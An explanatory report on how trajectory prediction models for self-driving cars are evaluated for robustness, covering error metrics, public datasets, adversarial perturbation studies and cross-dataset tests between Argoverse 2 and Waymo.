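# Robustness of trajectory prediction models for autonomous vehicles

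## How a self-driving car predicts the movement of others

A self-driving car uses trajectory prediction software to estimate where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds. The model, called a trajectory predictor, takes their recent movement, usually together with a map, and outputs their likely future paths. Engineers call each observed or predicted road user an agent, and the self-driving car the ego vehicle. Most current predictors are neural networks that learn from recorded traffic. Robustness is roughly a predictor's ability to stay accurate on new roads, in rare situations and with slightly faulty inputs. High accuracy on recordings similar to the training data is weak evidence of robustness.

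### Between perception and planning

The software usually works as a chain. Perception finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) and follows each one over time to produce a track. Prediction extends the tracks into the future. Planning chooses a path for the car that stays clear of the predicted paths of others, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes predictors that work directly from images and lidar points instead of tracks, which may avoid some of the errors that build up along the chain.

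Those errors matter because public benchmarks tend to assume perfect, noise-free input from perception, as Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*. For example, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, built the tracks in the robotaxi company Waymo's Open Motion Dataset with an offline system that had ample computing time and could use sensor data recorded after the moment being tracked. A car on the road has neither advantage, so its predictor works from rougher tracks than those used to calculate its benchmark score.

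For each agent at each time step, the input includes a position and usually a speed, a heading and a type (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist). The map adds lane lines, crosswalks and road edges, and in some datasets the state of the traffic lights. The same past can lead to several futures. For example, a car nearing a junction may turn or go straight. Most predictors therefore output K alternative futures for each agent, called modes, each with a probability. K is usually 6.

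The rest of this report uses the notation from *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024). X is the observed states of all agents over the last H time steps, and Y is their true states over the next T steps. The predictor M has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and its prediction is Ŷ = M(X). If M uses a map, the map is a second input alongside X. The observed period is called the history, and the future period is called the horizon. At ten samples a second, a 5-second history gives H = 50 and a 6-second horizon gives T = 60.

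Many models predict each agent's future separately, which is called marginal prediction. Suppose two cars face each other at a gap wide enough for one, and each has a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying the two marginal predictions gives a 25% probability that both cars enter the gap, although drivers would almost never do this. Joint prediction assigns probabilities to combined futures and can rule this one out. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the same simple network both ways and tested it on pairs of interacting agents, joint prediction reduced the average error over 8 seconds from 4.16 m to 3.81 m but made no difference over 3 seconds.

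### Inside a current predictor

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical predictor as an encoder, a decoder and a small output network. The encoder turns each agent's history and each piece of the map into a vector, a list of numbers. Most recent designs then use a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. Its central operation, attention, updates each vector with a weighted average of other vectors in the scene. The weights depend on the vectors' contents and on how the objects lie relative to each other. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) presents a predictor in which an agent's vector attends first to the agent's own past, then to nearby map elements, then to nearby agents. At the end, the modes of one agent attend to each other. The network uses distances, bearings and differences in heading instead of absolute coordinates, so it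 represents a left turn the same way at any junction. The decoder starts from K learned vectors, one for each mode, and the output network converts each into a path and a confidence score.

A recording contains only one future, the one that happened. If every mode had to match it during training, the K modes would end up nearly identical. The common solution is winner-takes-all training, which compares all K modes with the recorded future and adjusts only the closest one towards it. Zhou and colleagues explain that this method causes two problems. Some modes still end up nearly identical, and the network receives contradictory training signals about confidence, since one of two almost equal paths counts as right and the other as wrong.

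These networks have to be fast because the ego vehicle needs a new prediction several times a second. They are small by the standards of current AI, and the three that Xu and colleagues timed each have fewer than ten million parameters. The tests ran on a desktop graphics card, one scene at a time. QCNet, a 2023 design that outputs the whole future in one step, took 36 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues' own model, MoCAR, took 67 milliseconds. It predicts the future in segments of 1.5 seconds and looks up the map and the neighbours again after each. DONUT, a similar design with shorter segments, took 127 milliseconds, which would be too slow if the vehicle needed ten predictions a second, even on that hardware.

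### Measuring the error

Two measures underlie nearly all the others. Write ŷ(t) for the predicted position of an agent at step t and y(t) for the true one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between them over all future steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖, summed over t = 1, …, T

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

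If a three-step prediction has errors of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 m, the ADE is (0.5 + 1.5 + 4)/3 = 2 m and the FDE is 4 m. Errors usually grow with time, so the FDE tends to be larger than the ADE.

When a model predicts several modes, the usual scores count only the best one. The minADE and minFDE are the lowest ADE and FDE among the K modes, and under Waymo's formulas the two may come from different modes. If the predictor in the example adds a second mode with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m, its minADE drops to 0.3 m and its minFDE to 0.4 m. Neither score takes into account the probabilities the predictor assigns to the modes. If it gave the first mode a probability of 95% and the second 5%, a planner that acts on the most probable mode would expect the other car 4 m from where it ends up, but the minADE would still be 0.3 m.

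Brier-minFDE partly corrects for this. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) gives it as minFDE + (1 − p)², where p is the probability assigned to the best mode. In the example, it is 0.4 + 0.95² ≈ 1.30. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be 0.4 + 0.05² ≈ 0.40. The added term can never exceed 1, however wrong the predicted probabilities are.

Best-of-K scores such as minADE also improve when a predictor simply outputs more modes, so they are comparable only at the same K. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept falling as they raised K, while a score that accounts for confidence stopped improving at three to six modes.

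The miss rate is the share of cases in which no mode ends close enough to the agent's actual final position. The Argoverse benchmarks, from a second self-driving fleet, set the limit at 2 m. In the example, the first mode alone would count as a miss, but the second ends within the limit, so the case does not. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* rules use separate limits along and across the agent's direction of travel, and halve both for agents slower than 1.4 m/s, about walking pace. Miss rates from Argoverse and Waymo therefore cannot be compared.

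Collision rate and off-road rate measure whether a prediction is possible. Collision rate is the share of samples in which an agent's predicted path collides with a neighbouring agent. Waymo's version, the overlap rate, checks only the predicted path with the highest confidence. Off-road rate is the share of predicted paths with at least one point off the road. A path 4 m from the recorded one can be sensible, while a path 1 m from it can pass through a parked van, and only these two rates distinguish the cases.

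### The public datasets and the simplest baseline

Five datasets recur in work on robustness.

| Dataset | Size | History | Horizon | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 323,557 scenarios | 2 s | 3 s | Miami, Pittsburgh |
| Argoverse 2 | 250,000 scenarios | 5 s | 6 s | six US cities |
| Waymo Open Motion | about 104,000 segments of 20 s | 1 s | 8 s | six US cities |
| nuScenes | about 41,000 scenarios | 2 s | 6 s | Boston, Singapore |
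| rounD | over 13,000 road users | chosen by each study | chosen by each study | German roundabouts |

The Argoverse 1 figures come from *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024), and most of the others come from the Waymo and *Argoverse 2* (2023) dataset papers. Cars recorded the first four datasets as they drove. A drone filmed rounD, so that dataset shows all the traffic at a roundabout and has no ego vehicle. nuScenes has two samples a second, while Argoverse and Waymo have ten. A model trained on one dataset and applied to another has to handle such differences as well as new roads.

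Researchers normally train a predictor on one part of a dataset and test it on another. Argoverse 2 randomly assigns 80% of its scenarios to training, 10% to validation (choosing settings during development) and 10% to the final test. Waymo splits its scenes 70/15/15. Under a random split, the test scenarios come from the same cities and fleet as the training scenarios. This is called an in-distribution test, and it does not measure how well the predictor works elsewhere.

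Both teams searched their logs for interesting cases (merges, unprotected turns, sharp braking, crowds of agents), so neither dataset is a fair sample of ordinary traffic. Even so, most scenarios show plain driving. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) reports that the agent to predict travels straight in 18,518 of the 24,984 Argoverse 2 test scenarios, or 74%. A model can therefore score well on average there and still predict turns poorly.

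The simplest baseline is the constant-velocity model, which assumes that each agent keeps its present speed and direction. It needs no map and no training. It can be far off even on a straight road. If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes evenly to a stop over 6 seconds, the model predicts a position 60 m ahead, but the car stops after 30 m. On Argoverse 2 vehicles, the baseline has an ADE of 7.75 m, an FDE of 17.44 m and a miss rate of 89%. Learned models limited to a single mode reached an ADE of about 3 m in the same comparison. On Waymo, the baseline's average error for vehicles over 8 seconds is 11.0 m, compared with 1.34 m for the best network that Ettinger and colleagues trained, although that network had six modes and the baseline had one.

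These gaps overstate how bad the baseline is in daily traffic, because Waymo deliberately favoured test agents that do not move at constant velocity. On the older Argoverse 1, where the selection was milder, the baseline had an FDE of 7.89 m, better than the 8.12 m of a method that used the map and looked up similar past cases. The baseline also does much better on pedestrians, at 1.55 m on Waymo, because they are slow. According to *Argoverse 2*, however, a small error on a pedestrian can be more dangerous than a large one on a vehicle. The baseline is useful for studying robustness because it has no learned parameters and so cannot overfit, that is, pick up patterns that hold only in the training data. If a learned predictor becomes less accurate than the baseline on new data, some of what it learned is making its predictions worse.

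### The leaderboards in 2026

Progress on Argoverse 2 has slowed. BANet led a December 2022 snapshot of the leaderboard with a Brier-minFDE of 1.92 (lower is better). In Xu and colleagues' October 2026 comparison, which excludes ensembles (models whose outputs are combined), DONUT leads with 1.79, followed by MoCAR with 1.83 and DeMo, a 2024 model, with 1.84. On average, the closest of these three models' predicted paths ends about 1.17 m from the true endpoint, while the path each model rates most probable ends 3.7 to 4.1 m away.

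The same figures provide a rough check on the probabilities. Subtracting minFDE from Brier-minFDE leaves an average penalty of 0.63 for DONUT, 0.66 for MoCAR and 0.67 for DeMo. A predictor that gave each of its six modes a probability of one sixth, regardless of the scene, would incur a penalty of (5/6)² ≈ 0.69. By this measure, the leading models' probabilities are barely better than an even split. This is partly an artefact, because when several modes lie close together, which one comes out nearest is close to chance. But a planner needs those probabilities, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested theirs only for ranking, not for use in planning.

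Argoverse 2 scores also deserve more caution than before. The organisers used to keep the futures of the test scenarios secret and score entries on their own server. They have since released those futures, so only a team's own discipline now prevents it from tuning a model on the test data. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* reports that the full set was downloaded in October 2026.

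According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open. The main one ranks entries by soft mAP (mean average precision), which is higher when a model gives its highest confidence to predicted paths that match what happened. The score is an average over eight path shapes, from straight driving to U-turns, so rare manoeuvres count as much as common ones. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) report the best results on every measure of this benchmark with DONUT-NLL, a version of DONUT. The winning entry in the 2025 contest for interacting agents, by Zhou and colleagues, still had a miss rate of 38%, the share of cases in which none of its six joint predictions matched what the agents did.

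Knoche and colleagues observe that the leading models are trained to suit the measures of one benchmark, and that these measures conflict. They got their result by training DONUT-NLL to learn a probability distribution over futures, then using a separate step to pick the six paths and confidences that suit each measure. The gain suggests that part of any leaderboard position comes from fitting the output to the scoring rule, and such fitting does not help a car.

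## What robustness means and how to score it

Before testing a predictor for robustness, an engineer has to decide which changes it must withstand and what counts as withstanding them. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers and judged the term ill-defined because branches of machine learning use it differently. In trajectory prediction, robustness covers at least four requirements, and a predictor can meet one while failing another.

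### Four requirements

The most familiar requirement is a small error in new situations, such as a city missing from the training data. Write D for an error measure such as ADE, and s for the largest acceptable error. Over n recorded scenarios of the new kind, the requirement is

(1/n) · Σ D(M(Xᵢ), Yᵢ) ≤ s, summed over i = 1, …, n

The inputs here are ordinary recordings that nobody has altered. Stability, by contrast, concerns small changes to the input. Write X̃ for a perturbed version of the history X, and ε for the largest acceptable shift in the prediction. The output is stable if, for every X̃ in a stated set of small changes,

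D(M(X̃), M(X)) ≤ ε

This formula does not include the true future Y, so the test can be run without a recording of what happened next. For the same reason, a predictor that always outputs the same path would get a perfect score.

When a model predicts several possible paths, the tester has to compare the set from before the change with the set from after it. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) draw both sets, of six paths each, on a grid of half-metre cells. They divide the number of cells that both sets cover by the number that at least one covers. A result of 1 means the paths did not meaningfully change, and 0 means they do not overlap. The measure ignores speeds and probabilities.

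A stricter requirement bounds the error under the worst change within a limit r:

max D(M(X̃), Y) ≤ s, over all X̃ with ‖X̃ − X‖ ≤ r

*TrajPAC* (2023) introduced the terms "label robustness" for accuracy after an attack and "pure robustness" for stability after one. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines bounded error in two ways. The first requires every path the predictor may output to stay within s of the true future, Y. This works poorly for predictors with diverse modes. If one mode turns left and another goes straight, at least one will be far from Y, so s has to be large. The second counts only the path closest to Y, so it has the same weakness as best-of-K scores, because a planner may act on another path.

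Zhang and colleagues apply the limit r to each agent's whole history at once. With their eight past positions, r = 0.8 m allows one position to move by 0.8 m, or all eight by 0.28 m each (0.8/√8).

Stability and accuracy together imply bounded error. For a single predicted path, ADE obeys the triangle inequality:

D(M(X̃), Y) ≤ D(M(X̃), M(X)) + D(M(X), Y)

If a predictor has an error of 1 m on the clean input and a perturbation moves its output by at most 0.5 m, its error on the perturbed input cannot exceed 1.5 m.

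The fourth requirement is that the car using the predictions drives safely. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores a simulated drive on the ego vehicle's average speed, its jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes), and the share of time steps in which it is within 1 m of another agent. A correct prediction that arrives too late may worsen these scores much more than a wrong prediction about a car that is driving away, which may not affect them at all.

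### The TU Delft survey

The 2024 survey by Hagenus and colleagues at Delft University of Technology distinguishes two kinds of robustness to altered inputs. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand small worst-case perturbations. A claim of adversarial robustness means little without an attack model, which specifies precisely what the attacker may change and by how much. Natural robustness is the ability to withstand perturbations that respect the physical limits of real vehicles and resemble normal driving.

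Tocchetti and colleagues, on whom the survey draws, define natural robustness differently, and their examples are degraded images, such as noisy pictures taken in poor light. The difference matters for tracking errors. A perception error that makes a car's track jump half a metre sideways in a tenth of a second is natural in the everyday sense, but no car can drive that way. Such an error therefore fits neither of the survey's definitions well, although the survey includes sensor noise among its perturbations.

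Hagenus and colleagues treat overfitting as a separate concern, which arises when the training and test data come from different distributions. They divide the field into two ways of testing a predictor and four ways of improving it.

| Strategy | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test on sliced data | testing | score near-collisions or one city separately |
| Test on perturbed data | testing | add noise to positions, remove agents |
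| Slice the training set differently | improvement | find rare scenarios and adapt training to them |
| Add perturbed data to the training set | improvement | train on attacked histories |
| Change the architecture | improvement | use coordinates relative to the lane |
| Change the trained model | improvement | prune it, that is, remove some of its parameters |

In the survey, slices are used mainly to reveal overfitting, and perturbations are used mainly to measure adversarial robustness. A perturbed test checks stability if the tester compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the original prediction, and bounded error if the tester compares it with the recorded future.

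Hagenus and colleagues then classified 17 papers using this framework. Perturbation was the most common strategy for both testing and training, partly because it is easy to apply to a list of agents and positions. Training on perturbed data tended to reduce accuracy on clean data, so Hagenus and colleagues advise rechecking clean accuracy afterwards. None of the 17 papers changed a model after training it. Zhang and colleagues have since tried this, as have Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, by running a trained predictor on many noisy copies of its input and combining the outputs.

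Clean accuracy tends to fall, but there are exceptions even within the 17 papers. When Roelofs and colleagues trained a predictor with surrounding agents randomly removed, its error on clean data (minADE) rose from 0.900 to 0.948 m. When they removed only stationary agents, the error fell to 0.819 m.

### When the true future changes too

The formula for bounded error compares the prediction from a perturbed history with the recorded future. This is fair only if the agent would still have done what the recording shows. Suppose a car approached a junction at a steady speed and drove through. A tester alters the last second of its history so that it appears to brake hard, and the model now predicts that it will stop. The measured error is large, but the new prediction is reasonable because a car that really braked like that would probably have stopped.

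Whether predictions should still be compared with the recorded future depends on what the perturbation represents. If it represents a measurement error, the recorded future still applies, because the agent moved as recorded and only the sensors were wrong. If it represents different driving, the agent is assumed to have followed the altered path, and nobody knows what it would have done next. The same altered data can represent either case, so a test report has to specify which one applies.

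Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, give the example of a car that intends to turn left. An attack that alters the car's history can leave it unable to make the turn. If the model then predicts no turn, it is correct, so the attack hasn't fooled it. They tested this on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, with a horizon of 1.2 seconds. An attack on the car's acceleration and steering raised the model's ADE from 0.115 m to 1.030 m. When they also required that the car could still drive a path close to the recorded one, the ADE rose only to 0.250 m. This condition also weakened the attack, reducing the largest shift in the history from 0.84 m to 0.15 m on average, so changed futures don't explain the whole difference.

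Roelofs and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing perturbations that should leave the true future alone. If f is the true relation between a scene and what the ego vehicle does, they allow a change ΔX only if

f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y

They applied this to Waymo scenes by deleting agents judged to have no influence on the ego vehicle. Five people reviewed each scene, and an agent counted as influential if any of them thought it was. On average, 13% of agents counted as influential. The labels are a matter of judgement, since only one reviewer chose 24% of the influential agents. Reviewers also did not have to trace chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, they only had to count the one directly ahead of the ego vehicle, although braking by the first car could eventually affect the ego vehicle too. Some deletions may therefore have changed the ego vehicle's true future.

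Even with suitable perturbations, an average can hide instability. Deleting the uninfluential agents reduced the error in 43% of scenes for MultiPath++, one of the predictors tested, and these gains cancelled out many of the losses. Its average minADE rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 m. Roelofs and colleagues therefore average the size of the change in each scene, whatever its direction:

Abs(Δ) = (1/n) · Σ |minADE(X̃ᵢ) − minADE(Xᵢ)|, summed over i = 1, …, n

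By this measure, MultiPath++ changed by 0.141 m per scene, or 37.5% of its original error.

### Absolute error and relative degradation

Many studies summarise robustness as the percentage by which the error grows. Suppose a perturbation raises model A's error from 1.0 to 1.5 m and model B's from 3.0 to 3.3 m. B is more stable, because its error grows by only 10%, compared with 50% for A. But A's perturbed error is still half of B's clean error. If the acceptable error is 2 m, only A meets the limit, with or without the perturbation.

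A's error grows faster, which would matter under stronger perturbations. If both errors kept growing in proportion to the strength of the perturbation, both would reach 6 m at ten times the tested strength (1.0 + 10 × 0.5 = 3.0 + 10 × 0.3). The percentage is therefore useful as a warning about conditions beyond those tested, but a poor basis for choosing between models.

Published results include cases of this. Of the six model versions that Roelofs and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest relative change, 25.1%, also had the highest clean error, 0.900 m. The most accurate version had a clean error of 0.250 m and a relative change of 26.8%. In the 2026 smoothing experiments by Schumann and colleagues, the strongest attack raised the ADE of a predictor called ADAPT from 0.537 to 0.747 m on the rounD roundabouts, an increase of 39%. After heavy smoothing, the same attack raised it by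 less than 1%, from 3.541 to 3.565 m, but the error under attack was nearly five times as large as without smoothing.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) notes that "a weak predictor can degrade little simply because it had little to lose." It scores quality and stability separately, and the two rankings came out nearly opposite. A robustness result should give both the clean and the perturbed error in metres, with the percentage change as additional information.

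### Why ADE and FDE say little about collisions

Displacement error does not depend on the direction of a mistake or on what else is on the road. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to pass an oncoming car with a gap of 0.8 m. If the predictor places the other car 1 m too far away, the ego vehicle drives on safely. If it places the car 1 m too close, the ego vehicle may brake hard for a collision that would never have happened. If the other car actually drifts 1 m towards the ego vehicle and the predictor fails to predict it, they collide. The displacement error is 1 m in all three cases. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) notes that when agents are very close, equal errors can mean a collision or none. FDE measures only the error at the endpoint, so a predicted path that cuts through another car scores perfectly if it ends in the right place.

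The 2025 attack experiments by Schumann and colleagues show that displacement error and predicted collision rate can move in opposite directions. One attack, designed to maximise ADE, raised it from 0.115 to 4.045 m, while the share of predicted paths that hit the ego vehicle fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. Another attack, designed to hide a coming collision, raised ADE to only 0.562 m. The attacking car's altered future path hit the ego vehicle in 74% of cases, but only 1.9% of the predicted paths did. Both attacks moved the recorded positions freely and implied average accelerations above 30 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach. The experiments therefore prove that a prediction can miss a collision even when its displacement error is small, but not that this is common in traffic.

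Tran and colleagues found no strong correlation between ADE or FDE on a fixed dataset and driving performance in simulation. Their main explanation is that predictions affect what the ego vehicle does, and other drivers react to its behavior in ways that a recording cannot show.

### Writing a requirement that can be tested

Ideally, the acceptable error is based on what the car needs. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI safety, recommends deriving an AI component's requirements from several sources. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), these sources include the safety requirements assigned to the component, a definition of its possible inputs, and faults discovered in operation. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the guidance assumes someone has already translated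 the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over.

In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) demonstrate one way to do this for the horizon. They simulated a car travelling at 30 to 50 km/h as pedestrians crossed in front of it, and gave it perfect predictions of different lengths. After 6,600 runs, they concluded that the car needs a horizon of 1.6 seconds to prevent collisions. They left accuracy to future work, but it could be tested the same way, by adding known errors to the perfect predictions and finding the error size at which the car starts to hit pedestrians.

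A threshold without such a derivation is a convention. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses a limit of 1 m, which it describes as a practical tolerance and not a validated line between safe and unsafe predictions. The size of the perturbation also needs a justification. Schumann and colleagues' 2025 attacks move a car by at most 0.9 m because a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has that much room on each side.

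A requirement also has to specify where it applies. Engineers call this the operational design domain, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) defines as the conditions a system is designed for, such as places, times of day and types of road. With illustrative numbers, a complete requirement might read:

> The predictor's highest-probability path must end within 2 m of the agent's true position after 3 seconds in at least 99% of cases. This requirement applies in daylight on urban roads in Pittsburgh with speed limits up to 50 km/h, with every position in the agent's history shifted at random by up to 0.3 m to represent tracking error.

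If the shifts are treated as tracking error, the recorded future is still the correct reference for scoring. Scoring the most probable path prevents a poor prediction from passing because one of its other paths happened to be accurate. The predictor should meet the same limit on clean data, and a separate requirement has to cover collisions when the car uses these predictions to drive.

The required pass rate determines how much data the test needs. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent cases would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. A tester who sees none can claim, with 95% confidence, that the predictor meets the 99% requirement. Scenarios cut from the same drive are not independent, so a test that uses them needs more than 299. Showing a pass rate of 99.9% with the same confidence would take 2,995 independent cases without a failure, which may be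 more than a dataset contains for a rare situation.

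## Checking for overfitting with data from elsewhere

A predictor that meets such a requirement in Pittsburgh may fail it in Stuttgart, because some of the patterns it learned hold only in its training data. Tests on recordings from the same fleet cannot reveal this, so the tester needs recordings from another fleet and must first convert both datasets to the same format.

### How predictors overfit

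Some situations are too rare in the training data for a network to learn them. Argoverse 2, for example, contains few roundabouts. *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer et al., 2025) trained QCNet on Argoverse 2 and tested it at a roundabout recorded by a Bosch test car, where it had trouble keeping its predicted paths on the road. When QCNet was trained on Bosch's own recordings instead, its predicted paths followed the roundabout accurately.

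Another problem is that most vehicles in the recorded data keep moving as they were, so a network can reduce its average training error by extending the recent path and giving little weight to the map. This shortcut works equally well on any other dataset of mostly straight traffic, so testing on one may not reveal it. Scoring turns separately is a better test.

Networks can also memorise how a particular map is drawn. In *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, Yao (2026) explains that Argoverse 2 marks a straight piece of lane with only its start and end points, while Waymo places points all along it. Waymo's lane pieces are also longer and more curved. A network trained on Argoverse 2 could learn that two points mean a straight lane, which is true only of that map format.

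Networks can also rely on irrelevant agents, as Roelofs and colleagues found in their deletion experiments. For instance, a row of parked cars may indicate which way a street runs in the training cities but be misleading elsewhere.

Finally, every tracking system has its own pattern of noise. When Yao fitted smooth curves to 5 seconds of vehicle movement, the recorded positions differed from the curves by an average of 5.1 cm along the direction of travel in Argoverse 2 and 2.2 cm in Waymo's data. If a network estimates speed from two positions a tenth of a second apart, and they are off by 5 cm in opposite directions, the estimated speed is wrong by 1 m/s, which puts the predicted position off by 4 m after 4 seconds. A network trained on noisy tracks therefore has to learn to average over many positions, whereas one trained on clean tracks can rely on the last few and may then do badly on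 noisy tracks.

A random test split hides overfitting to patterns that are present in both parts of the data. According to Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, the two parts share the sensors, the map format, the processing, the places and the rules for selecting scenarios. Memorising any of these improves a network's test score. Demmler and colleagues kept each continuous recording within one part of their dataset, which prevents near-identical scenes from appearing in both training and test data. That is good practice, but the test scenes still come from the same cars, maps and software.

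### Setting up a cross-dataset test

A cross-dataset test trains a network on one dataset and scores it on another. The steps below follow the protocol that Yao and colleagues used for Argoverse 2 and Waymo, with additions from *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), which presents software that converts several datasets to one format.

1. Resample every track to the same rate, usually ten positions a second. nuScenes has only two, so interpolation has to supply the rest.
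2. Choose a history and a horizon that fit into the shorter recordings. A Waymo scenario lasts 9.1 seconds. Yao and colleagues used 5 seconds as history, as in Argoverse 2, which left a horizon of 4.1 seconds.
3. Keep only the map information that both datasets have, and space the map points equally. Yao and colleagues kept lane centrelines and crosswalks but dropped lane boundaries, which Waymo lacks inside junctions. Feng and colleagues place a map point every 0.5 m.
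4. Use the same agent types and the same inputs for each agent. Waymo records the size of each vehicle and Argoverse 2 does not, so a network trained with sizes would receive an empty input on Argoverse 2.
5. Apply one rule for choosing which agents to score. Argoverse 2 names one agent per scenario, while Waymo names up to eight and may include the ego vehicle. From Waymo's list, Yao and colleagues took the first agent that was visible throughout and was not the ego vehicle.
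6. Retrain each network on the converted data and check that its score at home stays close to the published one.
7. Test on the other dataset, then swap the two and repeat.

Conversion can make the task easier or harder. To check this, Yao and colleagues measured how far each Waymo agent departed from constant velocity. They split its movement over 4.1 seconds into a part along its initial heading and a part across it, and divided both by the distance it would have covered at its initial speed v:

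d = (distance along, distance across) / (v · 4.1 s)

An agent that keeps its speed and direction has d = (1, 0). A car at 10 m/s that brakes and covers 20.5 m instead of 41 m has d = (0.5, 0). The values of d varied more when the prediction started after 1.1 seconds, as in Waymo's own benchmark, than when it started after 5 seconds. The longer history therefore made the Waymo task easier, probably because some of the manoeuvres for which Waymo had selected these agents were in the history instead of the future.

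### Argoverse 2 and Waymo in both directions

Yao and colleagues compared QCNet with Forecast-MAE (FMAE), a network with a quarter as many parameters. The errors below are minADE values for the single most probable path over 4.1 seconds, taken from Yao's 2026 thesis, which extends the study.

| Trained on | Tested on | QCNet | FMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 | 0.902 m | 0.989 m |
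| Argoverse 2 | Waymo | 1.315 m | 1.744 m |
| Waymo | Waymo | 0.823 m | 0.889 m |
| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 1.659 m | 1.614 m |

QCNet and FMAE were both trained on Argoverse 2, where their errors differed by about 10%. On Waymo, QCNet's error rose by 45.8% and FMAE's by 76.3%. An engineer choosing between them from their Argoverse 2 scores would have had little warning that the gap would widen this much. Some of the increase may be due to map format, since Waymo's map points remained denser than Argoverse 2's after conversion. That part of the increase would not affect a car that always uses the same kind of map.

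The networks also differ in how they learn from agents that the benchmark does not score. Each scenario in this set-up has one scored agent, but the recorded futures of the many others can serve as additional training examples, a form of data augmentation. QCNet describes the scene from each agent's own position, predicts six paths for each agent and weights all their errors equally in training. FMAE describes everything from the scored agent's position, predicts only one path for each of the other agents and gives their errors less weight.

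Yao and colleagues retrained both networks without these additional examples. QCNet's final error (minFDE for the most probable path) rose by 1.07 m between Argoverse 2 and Waymo with the examples and by 1.80 m without them, so they had helped it considerably. FMAE did not benefit, as its minADE over six modes rose by 0.295 m with the examples and 0.279 m without.

When Yao and colleagues swapped the datasets, training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse 2, QCNet's error doubled and FMAE's rose by 82%. They had expected better results because Waymo provided 472,235 training samples and Argoverse 2 only 199,908. The additional examples no longer helped QCNet either, as its minADE over six modes rose by 0.330 m with them and 0.325 m without. In their 2025 study, they suggested that a memory limit was responsible, since it had forced them to give QCNet only the 80 nearest map elements. Yao later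 raised the number of elements to 150, but the examples still did not help.

The thesis offers three possible reasons for the poor transfer from Waymo. Networks trained on Waymo's cleaner tracks may not have learned to cope with the noise in Argoverse 2. The 5-second history had also made their training task easier. All the networks used training settings tuned for Argoverse 2. Yao did not test these explanations separately. Adding known amounts of noise to the Waymo tracks before training would directly test the first.

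### When the test itself is faulty

A cross-dataset result can also be wrong because of how the test was built. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports far larger errors in its baseline results, which use MTR, a transformer that won Waymo's 2022 prediction contest. MTR had a minADE over six modes of 0.41 m when trained and tested on Argoverse, but 6.85 m when trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse. Taken at face value, the Waymo-trained MTR was about twice as bad as a constant-velocity model, which assumes that every car keeps its speed and direction and had an error of 3.27 m.

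Two inconsistencies in the paper call for caution. Li and colleagues write that constant velocity beat MTR in the move from Argoverse to Waymo, but in their table MTR had the lower error, 5.03 m against 6.57 m. It is also unclear which version of Argoverse they used. They cite the 2019 dataset, Argoverse 1, and say that it contains only vehicles, which fits that version, but their default horizon is 8 seconds and an Argoverse 1 scenario lasts only 5 seconds in total.

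Li and colleagues probably tested on Argoverse 1 with a 3-second horizon. Their constant-velocity model had a final error of 8.04 m, which is close to the 7.89 m published for Argoverse 1 after 3 seconds and far from the 17.44 m published for Argoverse 2 after 6 seconds. If they did use Argoverse 1 with that horizon, the best of MTR's six paths ended 12.9 m from the true position after only 3 seconds.

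Tests with a unified format give much smaller errors over twice that time. *RetroMotion* (2025) compares networks trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2 in the UniTraj set-up, with a 6-second horizon. MTR and Wayformer, both transformers, each had a minFDE of 3.14 m. *RetroMotion*'s own network had 2.84 m, and AutoBot, the smallest of the three networks that Feng and colleagues tested, had 2.41 m. All four had much smaller errors than the constant-velocity model, although they made six predictions each and it made one. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports promising results for MTR and Wayformer on datasets they had not trained on.

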